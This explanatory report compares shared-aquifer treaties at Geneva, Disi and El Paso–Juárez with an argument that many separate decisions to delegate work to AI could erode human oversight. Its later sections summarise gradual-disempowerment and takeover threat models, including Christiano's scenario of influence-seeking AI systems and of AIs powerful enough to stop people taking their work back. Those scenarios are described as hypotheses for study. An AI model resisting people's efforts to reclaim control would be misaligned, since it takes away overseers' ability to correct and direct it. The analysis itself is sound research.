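A joint body does not guarantee fair management either. The list of joint measures includes the Western Aquifer, under Israel and the West Bank, where a Joint Water Committee regulates Palestinian wells. Sterckx and colleagues say that Israel uses its veto on the committee to block Palestinian water projects, and that the case hardly qualifies as cooperation.

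Governments have made treaties specifically for six shared aquifers, according to *Trust and incentives for transboundary groundwater cooperation* (Penny, Müller-Itten and colleagues, 2021). Four of the treaties, including the Guarani agreement, rely on general principles. Only the treaties for Geneva and Disi restrict pumping.

### Geneva: paying to refill the aquifer

Geneva takes about 80 percent of its drinking water from the lake and about 20 percent from wells (de los Cobos 2019, *L'aquifère transfrontalier du Genevois*). The aquifer that supplies most of the well water runs along the canton's southern border and into France. It is about 19 kilometres long and covers only 31 square kilometres.

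Geneva began pumping the aquifer in the 1940s, and nearby French towns followed in the 1960s. Gabriel de los Cobos, a former head of the canton's hydrogeology branch, reports in *The MAR of the Geneva aquifer (Switzerland-France)* (2026) that pumping reached as much as 14 million cubic metres a year. (MAR stands for managed aquifer recharge, the deliberate refilling of an aquifer.) The water level fell by 7 to 9 metres in 20 years, and some wells ran dry.

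No single body could limit pumping on both sides, because the canton and the French authorities each had power only over their own wells. A new plant to treat lake water would have cost the canton about 150 million francs. Refilling the aquifer would cost only 20 million, according to Swissinfo's *What it takes to preserve groundwater across borders in Geneva*. But French wells could then have pumped out water that Geneva had paid to put in, so refilling made sense only with an agreement.

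The two sides started a joint study of the aquifer in 1972. The French pulled out in 1975, saying they would use another source. They came back in 1978, and that year the canton and the prefecture of Haute-Savoie, the neighbouring French department, signed the arrangement. It created a joint commission and required a meter on every well. Geneva paid for the recharge plant. French towns near the border may pump 2 million cubic metres a year free and have to pay towards the recharge if they take more, up to a fixed limit. A new convention replaced the arrangement in 2007, with French local councils signing in place of the prefecture.

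The plant opened in 1980. It draws water from the Arve, a river that rises near Mont Blanc, filters it and lets it seep into the ground through 5 kilometres of perforated pipe. Operators run it mostly in autumn and winter, when the river carries less silt. They have added more than 300 million cubic metres so far. The original 20 million francs comes to about 7 centimes per cubic metre added, before running costs.

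The water level has stabilised even though pumping has hardly fallen. De los Cobos gives pumping since 1980 as 12 to 15 million cubic metres a year, about the same as the rate that drained the aquifer, while the plant added 7 to 10 million. Geneva is therefore good evidence that two countries can share the cost of adding water, but much weaker evidence about whether they would agree to use less.

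The free allowance also weakens the incentive to conserve, because a French town pumping up to 2 million cubic metres saves nothing on recharge costs by pumping less. Punjab's free electricity creates the same problem on a larger scale. In 2024 the two sides were negotiating new terms that would charge for every cubic metre. In return, the French councils would gain more say in decisions and the right to pump more, but would have to take less from smaller aquifers that feed rivers flowing into Geneva.

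In 2017 the canton had to shut the recharge plant because the groundwater contained perchlorate, a chemical used in explosives. Investigators traced it to a factory at Chedde, in France, less than 60 kilometres from Geneva. The factory has made such chemicals since the late nineteenth century, and in 1919 it tipped about 5,000 tonnes of surplus perchlorate into the Arve. Switzerland and France agreed on a limit of 4 micrograms per litre for wells. A complaint that went to a court in Grenoble in 2018 is still under investigation. In September 2026 de los Cobos expected the plant to restart that autumn, after nine years of closure.

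The commission has authority over the aquifer but not over a factory upstream on the Arve, the river that refills it. De los Cobos wants politicians to commit to assessing pollution risks across the river's whole catchment. He also warns that engineers who have known the plant for decades are retiring, that their replacements have no experience of running it, and that funding is declining. Planners expect Greater Geneva to need about 30 percent more water by 2030–2040.

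### When a treaty is worth signing

Penny and colleagues, one of whom is de los Cobos, built a model of two countries deciding whether to sign a treaty that limits pumping. Each country earns the value of its water minus the cost of lifting it, and the cost rises with depth:

depth = starting depth + D × own pumping + C × neighbour's pumping

D is the effect of a country's pumping on its own wells, and C is the effect of its neighbour's pumping on those same wells. The ratio of C to D, called connectivity, is zero if the two countries' wells are too far apart to affect each other. It is one if the aquifer behaves like a bathtub, where pumping by either country lowers the water equally for both. Without a treaty, each country pumps the amount that earns it the most. Under a treaty, the two choose the amounts that earn the most in total.

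Signing a treaty is also risky, because a country's neighbour may secretly keep pumping. The table shows results for the simplest version of the model, in which the countries are identical, the treaty costs nothing to run and more water is always useful. In the last column, one country keeps its promise while the other pumps the amount that suits it best. All changes are relative to having no treaty.

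| Connectivity | Cut in pumping under the treaty | Gain if both comply | Loss to an honest country if the other cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bathtub) | 25% | 12.5% | 15.6% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

In the bathtub case, a country should sign only if it thinks its neighbour is at least 56 percent likely to comply. That confidence is much easier to reach when every well has a meter, as in Geneva.

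The gains are small compared with the earlier model, where a hundred farms could raise their earnings fiftyfold by agreeing. They are smaller because, with only two players, each already bears at least half of the harm it does. But the model treats a country as if one person controlled all its pumps. This is nearly true of Geneva, where public water suppliers run a handful of wells, but it would be far from true of Indian Punjab, where the government could sign a treaty and still be unable or unwilling to make farmers comply.

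The effect of volume limits also depends on the value of the water, and they work best when another source exists but costs more. A country with a cheap alternative barely uses the aquifer and doesn't need a treaty, while a country with no affordable alternative will pump all it needs whatever the treaty says.

Penny and colleagues applied a version of the model to Geneva's history. It predicted that a treaty was more likely than not in 1974, unlikely while the French were pursuing a cheap alternative, and likely again in 1978. This is a fairly weak test, because they already knew what had happened and changed the inputs to match. But it does show that cost alone could explain why the French withdrew and then returned.

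### Disi: keeping the wells apart

Jordan and Saudi Arabia, which have far less water than Geneva, share a fossil sandstone aquifer that Jordanians call Disi and Saudis call Saq. It covers about 308,000 square kilometres, mostly under desert. Farms in both countries have pumped it for decades, and since 2013 a pipeline has carried some of the water to Amman, Jordan's capital.

By then pumping had changed the flow of water across the border, according to a UN report that Sterckx and colleagues cite. Eckstein (2015) recounts in *The Newest Transboundary Aquifer Agreement* that competing needs and poor knowledge of the aquifer had prevented a compromise. The two governments signed an agreement on 30 April 2015.

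The Disi agreement restricts where each country can pump but doesn't limit how much. A protected area extends up to 10 kilometres from the border, and each government had five years to end all pumping inside it. Next to it is a management area, reaching to about 26 kilometres, where wells may supply towns but not farms. The agreement also bans polluting the aquifer, and a joint technical committee oversees the zones.

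Distance gives strong protection against the effects of pumping. Under the Theis formula, a given drop in water level takes four times as long to appear twice as far away. In the USGS's example, the drop that appeared 3 kilometres from the well after ten years would take 40 years to appear at 6 kilometres and 1,000 years at 30 kilometres. But the effects travel much faster in the confined parts of the Disi aquifer.

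In *How Jordan and Saudi Arabia are avoiding a tragedy of the commons*, Müller, Müller-Itten and Gorelick (2017) combined a game-theory model of the two countries with a regional groundwater model to see what the zones achieve in the real aquifer. They used three separate methods to estimate farms' water use from satellite images. They concluded that the no-pumping zone would prevent the two countries from overpumping at each other's expense until at least 2075.

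They compare an aquifer with well-separated pumping to an egg carton rather than a bathtub. Each country's wells make their own hollow in the water table, and pumping in one hollow barely affects the other. A country that leaves water in its own hollow can expect to find it there later, which removes the main reason not to save it. In the table above, the zones move the two countries from the top row towards the bottom one, where a treaty to limit volumes would gain them almost nothing and neither has to trust the other much.

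Compliance is also easy to check. Irrigated fields in a desert show up on satellite images, so either government can see whether the other is irrigating inside the protected area. Under a cap on volume, each would need to read the other's meters.

None of this stops the aquifer from being depleted. *Spatially refined satellite gravimetry captures human signatures in global terrestrial water storage* estimates that the surrounding region loses 12.7 cubic kilometres of water a year, over six times Saudi Arabia's yearly renewable supply. That figure covers a wide area and all kinds of water, but the study reports that the loss largely affected the Saq aquifer. Penny and colleagues point out that the agreement turns depletion into a domestic matter. Each government now has sole control of the water its own wells can reach, so it may use that water up if it likes, but it can no longer blame its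 neighbour for the depletion. The draft articles on aquifers recognise that using up a fossil aquifer can be a reasonable choice.

### El Paso and Ciudad Juárez

El Paso in Texas and Ciudad Juárez in Mexico face each other across the Rio Grande and together have more than two million people. Both cities pump groundwater from the Hueco Bolson, a basin of sand and gravel beneath them. Sterckx and colleagues list the Hueco among their documented cases of cross-border harm. Pumping has reduced or reversed the flow of groundwater across the border, changed the exchange of water between the aquifer and the river, and made some of the groundwater saltier. The researchers found no joint measures to deal with these effects.

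Two treaties divide the Rio Grande between the United States and Mexico, but neither allocates groundwater. Under a 1906 convention, the United States delivers a fixed amount of river water to Mexico near Juárez each year, or less in severe droughts. A 1944 treaty divides the river further downstream.

The two countries have limited pumping at the border only once, on a different stretch near San Luis, between Arizona and Sonora. In 1973 they capped pumping within 5 miles (8 kilometres) of the border there, as part of a settlement over salty water in the Colorado River. They meant the cap to last until they reached a general agreement on border groundwater, but more than 50 years later they still have not reached one.

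For much of that time, the two countries did not know how many aquifers they shared. A 2015 report identified 11. Rosario Sánchez of Texas A&M University and a colleague have since mapped 72, using sources that go back to nineteenth-century geological surveys. The work took ten years, according to High Country News' *Researchers solve one of the borderlands' biggest water puzzles*. Other studies count 28 or 34, depending on where they draw the boundaries. In the policy brief *Transboundary Aquifers*, Sánchez and Cruz (2025) estimate that 7 to 9 million people in the border region depend on shared aquifers for domestic and farm water.

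Authority over groundwater is hard to coordinate across this border. In Mexico, groundwater belongs to the nation and a federal agency issues the permits. In the United States, the states mostly regulate it. New Mexico, which the Hueco also reaches, manages its groundwater through a state engineer. In Texas the rule of capture applies, and well owners outside special districts do not have to report how much they pump, according to APM Research Lab's *Ten Across*. Even if a US president signed an agreement with Mexico, somebody would still have to impose the limits on Texan landowners.

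So far the two countries have concentrated on studying the aquifers they share. In 2006 the US Congress set up the Transboundary Aquifer Assessment Program, a joint effort with Mexico whose priorities include the Hueco. Under the programme's framework, the findings will not limit what either country does in its own territory. The cities' water utilities also signed a non-binding memorandum in 1999 to exchange information.

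A newer study, summarised in Water Politics' *A Border-Wide Approach To Transboundary Aquifer Management*, identifies the parts of each aquifer where pumping is most likely to matter across the border. The most vulnerable are in New Mexico and Chihuahua, the state that includes Juárez. *New Level-3 datasets demonstrate that robust field-level groundwater use accounting is possible* (Carter, Caldwell and colleagues, 2026) uses satellite data to estimate groundwater use at 34 border aquifers, down to single fields and wells. These estimates could make up for many missing records, though they should work better for farms, whose crops are visible from above, than for a city's drinking-water wells.

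Better data would not settle who should pump less. The cities' wells are at the border, so a buffer like the one at Disi would mean closing them. Refilling the aquifer, as at Geneva, requires a river with spare water, and other users already claim most of the Rio Grande. Juárez gets nearly all its water from wells, and in the model a limit on volume has little effect at that end of the range.

El Paso has more options than Juárez. It uses river water in good years, desalinates brackish groundwater at a large plant, and returns treated wastewater to the Hueco. Some of the water it returns or leaves in the ground may end up in Juárez's wells. The two cities could address this with an arrangement like Geneva's, sharing the cost of treating water and refilling the aquifer in proportion to what each pumps. But Juárez is the poorer city, and the plan would need meters that both sides trust.

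### Parties, distance, money and meters

| | Geneva | Disi | El Paso and Juárez |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to agree | A Swiss canton and French local authorities | Two national governments | Two national governments, Texas, New Mexico and two city utilities |
| Where the wells are | Within a few kilometres of the border | Mostly beyond a no-pumping zone up to 10 km deep | Along the border |
| What the rules limit | How much French towns pump | Where each country pumps | Nothing |
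| Who pays | Geneva built the plant, and French towns contribute above a free allowance | Each country pays for its own wells | Each city pays for its own supply |
| Who measures | Meters on every well and a joint commission | A joint technical committee | Each side separately, with some joint studies |

At first, none of the three aquifers had a body with authority on both sides of the border. Geneva and its neighbours created a commission to fill that role. Jordan and Saudi Arabia reduced the need for one by moving their wells apart, so that most of the remaining problem falls under one government or the other. At El Paso, there is still no body with authority on both sides. The two national governments could negotiate through their existing boundary commission, as they did in 1973, but they are not obliged to.

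Geneva's wells are as close to the border as El Paso's, so distance does not explain the whole difference. Geneva had a cheap way to add water and few parties to persuade. The canton was also willing to pay first, financing the plant and giving the French towns some of the water free. It could afford this because the alternative would have cost it more than seven times as much.

Many specialists conclude that local authorities should run shared aquifers. De los Cobos credits local authorities with much of Geneva's success, and they can move faster than national governments. Geneva and its neighbours took six years to go from a joint study to a signed agreement, while Switzerland and France needed almost 14 years of talks to agree on the Rhône and Lake Geneva, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland and France sign accords to manage shared waters*.

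The wider evidence for local management across international borders is limited. Local or regional bodies alone adopted five of the ten joint measures that Sterckx and colleagues found, but three of those were agreements between regions of Belgium or states of Australia. Only the other two, for the Geneva aquifer and a hot-water aquifer under Bavaria and Upper Austria, crossed an international border. The parties in Belgium and Australia also shared a national government and national courts, unlike El Paso and Juárez.

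## How many separate decisions to use AI could weaken human oversight

Some researchers think people could gradually lose control of AI systems through many separate decisions to delegate work to them, much as separate well owners drain an aquifer. Delegation means giving an AI system a task or decision that a person used to handle or check. Oversight capacity is people's ability to understand, check, correct and reverse what AI systems do.

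The argument has five premises:

- Each organisation gains by delegating.
- Each delegation takes a little from oversight capacity, because people check less, practise less or train fewer successors.
- Part of that loss falls on people outside the organisation.
- When rivals delegate, an organisation that holds back pays for it.
- The loss is hard to see and slow to repair.

If all five are true, oversight can weaken even though no AI system seeks power and nobody has chosen to weaken it. There is good evidence that delegating work to AI benefits those who do it, in at least some kinds of work, but much less evidence that it is reducing society's ability to oversee AI.

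### From Christiano to "gradual disempowerment"

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems on human feedback, published an early version of the argument, *What failure looks like*, in March 2019. He expected machine learning to make people better at getting whatever they can measure, which could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". A hospital, for example, can count the patients it treats more easily than it can tell whether each got the right advice. The second half of the post describes a sudden breakdown, after systems that try to expand their own influence come to dominate. Christiano doubted that an AI catastrophe would begin with a powerful, malicious system surprising its creators.

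In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why delegation might become impossible to undo. If people handed their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they would have no other way to get it done, and the AIs together would be powerful enough to stop anyone who tried to take the work back.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed version of this argument. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also need human work and thought, so they can't neglect people too badly. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because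 they have never seen a society without it.

If AI systems did most of the work, that dependence would end. People would also have less power to steer the economy deliberately, because they would earn less and have less to spend. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue, whose governments need less from their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them.

Competition drives the process in this account. Companies that insist on strict human oversight lose ground to companies that give AI systems more control. A human expert takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI system for the cost of running it. Firms and students also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. The expectation is partly self-fulfilling, since AI faces less competition once fewer people have learned the skill.

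Kulveit and colleagues argue that when governments step in to fix one problem, they can make another worse. A state could deal with poverty by taxing AI companies and paying an income to people without jobs, but its citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. They might stay comfortable but have little say, or, at worst, be unable to afford land, energy or food. Kulveit and colleagues admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping this.

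This claim is broader than a claim about losing oversight. People could lose influence over the economy while still being able to check what AI systems do, though they would find it hard to keep that influence if they couldn't check. *Gradual Disempowerment* also makes an argument about the future and presents no new data. The figures it cites show stability so far. For instance, pay for human labour has stayed at about 60 percent of US economic output for over a century.

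*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies AI risks, describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent behind it and no single defining event. Like aquifer depletion, it may therefore be a problem without an owner.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions an assumption that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario shares with one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which small harms build up until some trigger causes a collapse. Both assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is a fair challenge to the most extreme outcome, which requires AI that can do almost everything people do. But tools that people already use could cause a loss of oversight, so that loss could continue even if AI progress stopped now.

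### A million lines of code in eleven days

Software offers a striking example of how much delegation can save. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how Anthropic's Claude translated a large program from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. The program, Bun, runs JavaScript code and has over 22 million downloads a month. It had 535,496 lines of Zig. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the job took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at Anthropic's prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year, and says that in practice they would never have done it. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the AI system.)

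Most of the checking was automatic. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change, under instructions to assume it was wrong. The finished program then had to pass Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. Sumner monitored the process, confirmed the reviewers were catching real errors, and read much, but not all, of the code.

The translation added 1,009,272 lines, more than anyone could have read in the time available. If a careful reader gets through 400 lines an hour, reading them all would take about 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. At its fastest, Claude produced about 1,300 lines a minute, so each minute of output would take that reader over three hours to read.

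People therefore looked at a much smaller share of the code than if engineers had written it, but its quality does not seem to have suffered. The translation broke 19 things that had worked, and the team has fixed them all. The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. Some oversight improved, because Rust automatically rejects many memory errors that the engineers previously had to find themselves.

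But this job was unusually easy to check, because the new program could be compared with the old one and a large set of tests already existed. The new code also follows the original so closely that, according to Sumner, anyone who understood the old version can understand the new one. A program that AI writes from scratch has no original to compare it with, and may have few tests.

Scientists also report gains from AI. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) analysed about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. They also reported spending a lot of time checking AI output. These are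 the scientists' own estimates, and most of the researchers who collected them work for Google, which sells AI.

A growing backlog doesn't necessarily mean that checking has got worse. Suppose a laboratory used to come up with ten ideas a month and test eight. With AI, it comes up with twenty and tests ten. It tests more ideas than before, but its backlog grows by ten a month instead of two. The harm comes if people begin to treat the untested ideas as tested.

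In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academics to see how often scientists question what AI gives them. The academics asked for clarification, checking or changes after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the work needed more expertise. This is encouraging, because they seem to pay most attention where it matters most. However, OpenAI ran this study of its own product, and chat records don't include any checking that scientists do in the laboratory or at a desk.

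### What happens to doctors' skills

People who rely on AI may also lose the skill they need to notice its mistakes. Doctors have tested this in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Checking whether the AI has missed an adenoma takes the same skill as finding one without it.

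In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the researchers counted only examinations done without AI, and compared the three months before the centres introduced it with the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648. If the drop was real, about one patient in 17 had adenomas that doctors would previously have found but now missed. But the researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so a difference in season or in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

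A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

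| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start, after adjusting for differences between patients.

The Polish study measured doctors' unassisted examinations while they were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegian study tested doctors who had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. But most hospitals that buy such a system will want to keep it, so this offers little reassurance.

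The Norwegian trial is also less conclusive than it looks, because it can't rule out a drop among experienced doctors nearly as large as the Polish one. Given the number of examinations, their true rate after AI could be anywhere from about 23 to 31 percent.

Other evidence weighs against skill loss. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Okumura and others in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline over three years, although improvement with practice could have hidden a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors in Poland and found that those who had trained with AI did better in their later examinations. Taken together, the colonoscopy studies show that skill loss is a real possibility but do not yet establish it.

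### Fewer beginners, fewer experts later

Oversight capacity could also shrink because fewer people enter a profession. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a study of US payroll records from the company ADP by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady or grew.

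Critics point out that US interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and that technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, so these companies might have cut junior jobs even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for anything that affects a whole company equally, but that doesn't account for a slump that hits mainly junior programmers. In October 2025, researchers at the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found no discernible disruption from AI in the US job market as a whole. Both findings can be true because young workers in jobs exposed to AI are a small part of that market.

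Even if AI did cause the fall, that wouldn't show that there will be too few experts later. Companies might train fewer beginners but train them better, or people might learn to check AI in some other way, but nobody has measured this.

Companies do have an incentive to use AI instead of training beginners. Suppose, with invented figures, that training a beginner costs a company $100,000 more than having AI do the same work. She later becomes an expert who can catch errors worth $150,000, but spends 60 percent of her career with other employers. The company gets back only $60,000, so it saves $40,000 by not hiring her, while everyone together loses $50,000. Employers have always trained people who then leave, but AI makes this problem worse if it removes the simple work that used to pay for the training.

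Such a gap would also take a long time to close, because an expert with ten years' experience in 2036 has to start in 2026. If a profession hired few beginners for five years and then resumed normal hiring, it would still be short of experienced people a decade later.

### Papers that their authors may not understand

Academic publishing gives a clearer example of one person's delegation to AI taking up someone else's time. STOC is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and a committee of 99 researchers selects its papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important problem without understanding the problem or why it matters. The committee expected more papers, more mediocre ones, and speakers who couldn't answer basic questions about their own results.

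The first prediction has come true. The conference received about 800 papers in each of the previous two years, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. STOC's public list shows 1,665. That is about 17 papers per committee member, when 800 papers would have been about eight. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, received 12,000 papers for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. Using AI saves authors time but takes up more of the reviewers' time.

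The STOC committee responded with rules that it calls experiments. Authors may submit at most five papers each, under their own names, and the papers are public from the start. Everyone, including reviewers, may use AI but must say how. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow a reviewer to reject a paper just because the talk is poor.

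The videos are a quick way to test understanding. Watching all 1,665 would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each committee member, far less time than checking the proofs. The test works whether the author or an AI system found the result.

The committee does not say how many authors fail to understand their papers. Some of the extra papers probably come from capable researchers who now work faster, and many may be correct and useful. The evidence that authors' use of AI shifts work onto reviewers is solid, but the claim that understanding is being lost is the committee's judgement about its own field.

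Two other examples fit the same pattern. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* that AI tools help the careers of the scientists who use them but narrow the range of what science as a whole studies. The *2027 Author Guidelines* for CVPR, a computer vision conference, let each author submit only one paper none of whose authors is qualified to review for the conference. The organisers don't give AI as the reason, but the rule makes it harder to use other people's reviewing time without being able to offer any in return.

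### How much it costs to hold back

If AI saves a scientist seven hours in a 40-hour week, a colleague who refuses to use it gets about 15 percent less done in the same time, which could matter when the two apply for the same job. Aiken (2026) argues that science rewards speed and volume, which puts researchers under immense pressure to use AI whether or not it improves their work. In a survey of researchers around the world, 58 percent used AI tools in 2025, up from 37 percent a year earlier, but only 27 percent thought they had enough training in them. Of the respondents in the United States, 22 percent expected AI to improve the quality of their work.

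One would expect these figures if people felt they had no choice, but the figures don't prove that they did. A researcher may use AI simply because it saves her an evening, without expecting it to improve her paper.

FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-generated text from papers in 2026. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Preparing for FAccT 2027* that the 2027 conference will allow it if authors disclose it. They say the change brings FAccT closer to the policy of ACM, the computing society behind the conference. They do not mention competition from other conferences, so the change is weak evidence that rivalry forced the organisers to relax the ban.

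Limiting the use of AI doesn't always put an organization at a disadvantage. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more growths with AI than without it, so a hospital could have left it switched off for them without finding fewer. In medicine and aviation, regulators can also require every competitor to check its work, which removes most of the competitive disadvantage of being careful.

Kulveit and colleagues make a stronger claim, that companies with strict oversight may become uncompetitive altogether. Nobody has tested this by comparing similar companies that check AI closely with others that don't, so it is one of the more speculative parts of the argument, though it is plausible in industries where speed matters most.

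### Can AI check AI?

A common objection is that AI can do much of the checking, which could let people review more work than ever even though each person reads less of it. The Bun rewrite supports this objection, since the Claude reviewers found many errors before the code went into use. STOC's committee also expects reviewers to use AI to look for mistakes, as long as they still judge the papers themselves.

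This works better when the checker makes different mistakes from the writer. Suppose two reviewers each miss one error in ten. If their misses are unrelated, only one error in a hundred gets past both. If they are copies of the same AI system and miss the same things, one in ten gets past both. The real figure will usually be somewhere in between.

Some of the errors in Bun got past the two reviewers and more than a million automated checks. In one case, a line of Zig did necessary work inside a test that always runs. The Rust version looked almost identical, but Rust removes that kind of test, and everything inside it, from the version users receive. Part of the program therefore stopped working for users, while the developers' own version ran normally.

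AI is worse at checking work when there is no test for the work to pass. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports an experiment in which 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that AI had generated from their own papers. Leading AI systems that rated the same ideas agreed only weakly with the scientists. A small system trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27 percent better and was about as consistent as human peer reviewers. AI can learn to judge research better, but this system learned from people who still had the expertise to judge research themselves.

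People who build these tools also see checking as a problem. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for science funders and policymakers is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

This objection holds where there is a reliable test that doesn't depend on an AI system's opinion, as with a computer-checked proof or a program that must match an older one. In those cases, AI may well improve oversight overall. When checking depends on judgement, AI can help experts, but replacing them would also remove the people whose judgement it learns from.

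### Would organisations notice?

Another objection is that organisations have good reason to notice when their work gets worse. Bun's users would have complained if it had kept crashing. STOC's committee changed its rules before the 2027 conference, and had numbers from other conferences to guide it. Neither Bun nor STOC needed anyone in charge of AI oversight across the whole economy.

But Bun and STOC had quick feedback, and the problem affected people who could do something about it. A growth that a doctor misses may turn into cancer years later, when the patient may be at a different hospital. A software company that stops hiring beginners might not see a shortage of experts for ten years, and all its competitors would face the same shortage.

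Results can also improve while skills decline, so the loss can be hard to see even in a hospital that carefully measures its results. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found growths in 39.5 percent of examinations with AI, up from 31.9 percent. That was a welcome improvement, but these numbers would not have shown any decline in the doctors' own skill. Researchers found the Polish drop only because they looked separately at examinations without AI.

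Kulveit and colleagues also argue that even if people notice what is happening, they may be unable to agree to stop it, because companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. The tobacco industry did this for decades. It is reasonable to expect AI companies to lobby too, but governments eventually acted against the tobacco industry despite its wealth. The idea that AI companies would become too powerful for governments to act against them remains a conjecture.

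### Would a well-designed AI system warn people?

A third objection is that AI systems that do what their users really want would warn them. An AI assistant could tell a doctor that she was finding fewer growths on her own, or an engineer that nobody on the team still understood a piece of code.

A warning like this would help when the person who hears it would also suffer the harm, as with the doctor, who has every reason to practise. It helps less when the harm falls on others. In the earlier hiring example, an AI adviser could explain to the company that its industry would run short of experts. But the company would still save $40,000 by not hiring the beginner, and an adviser that served it faithfully might have to say so. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that each AI system can do exactly what its user asks while society as a whole drifts toward an outcome nobody wanted.

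AI advisers might also help companies agree to train more beginners together. Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this objection, since their proposals include AI delegates that represent people's interests. But to know that a delegate really represented their interests, people would have to be able to check what it does, and they might be losing that ability.

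## Where the comparison between groundwater and AI oversight holds and where it fails

Several researchers have described people's ability to check AI as a shared resource that separate users can deplete. Nobody appears to have compared it with groundwater, so critics have not tested the comparison made here.

The closest earlier work is Lovett's *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026), which treats the expertise of a whole profession as a commons. Lovett compares employers that replace junior staff with AI to herders who overgraze a pasture, and also mentions fisheries and forests. Lovett says that the depletion of expertise across a whole profession is a prediction and that nobody has observed it yet. *Borrowed expertise* (2026), a Brookings commentary by a university professor, likewise calls today's experts "a stock, not a flow".

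Other work on AI and shared resources puts AI in a different role. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes AI agents that together drain a reservoir. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) studies AI agents that take too much from a common pool, and gives an aquifer as an example. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the shared resource is data, computing power or the trained models.

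### What would be running out

The people who know enough to catch AI's mistakes are like the water in an aquifer. Training newcomers is like recharge, and delegating work to AI is like pumping. Each profession is roughly its own aquifer, because a radiologist can't fill in for a missing bridge engineer.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give expertise an equation much like a water budget:

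change in expertise = δ × study^γ × practice^(1 − γ) − losses

Here δ sets how fast people learn, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much study matters compared with practice. Losses are a fixed share of the stock each year. Practice is routine work plus time in simulations, with unrealistic simulations counting for less. Because the equation multiplies study by practice, no amount of study produces new experts once practice falls to zero.

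As an invented example, suppose that study and practice matter equally (γ = ½). A profession has 100 units of expertise, loses 5 percent of its stock a year and trains just enough people to replace the loss. If AI takes over three quarters of the routine work, the supply of new expertise halves, from 5 units a year to 2.5. The stock falls to about 89 units after five years, 80 after ten and 68 after twenty, and eventually settles at 50.

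In this equation, delegation cuts the recharge and takes nothing out of the stock, so it is more like paving over the ground where rain soaks in than like pumping. Efficient sprinklers in Kansas also cut recharge, because the water that old sprinklers wasted had been seeping back into the aquifer. Lovett points out that employers kept up the supply of experts by accident, because they needed junior staff to do the routine work.

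Delegating work to AI can directly use up other people's reviewing time. cURL, a free program for transferring data, used to pay people who reported security bugs. According to *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026), AI-generated reports had cut the share of valid ones to about 5 percent by July 2025, so volunteers had to read about 20 reports to find a real bug. cURL ended the payments in January 2026. But volunteers have new hours each day, so their reviewing time is more like a river that too many people draw from at once than an aquifer.

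### The pumping model with a private loss

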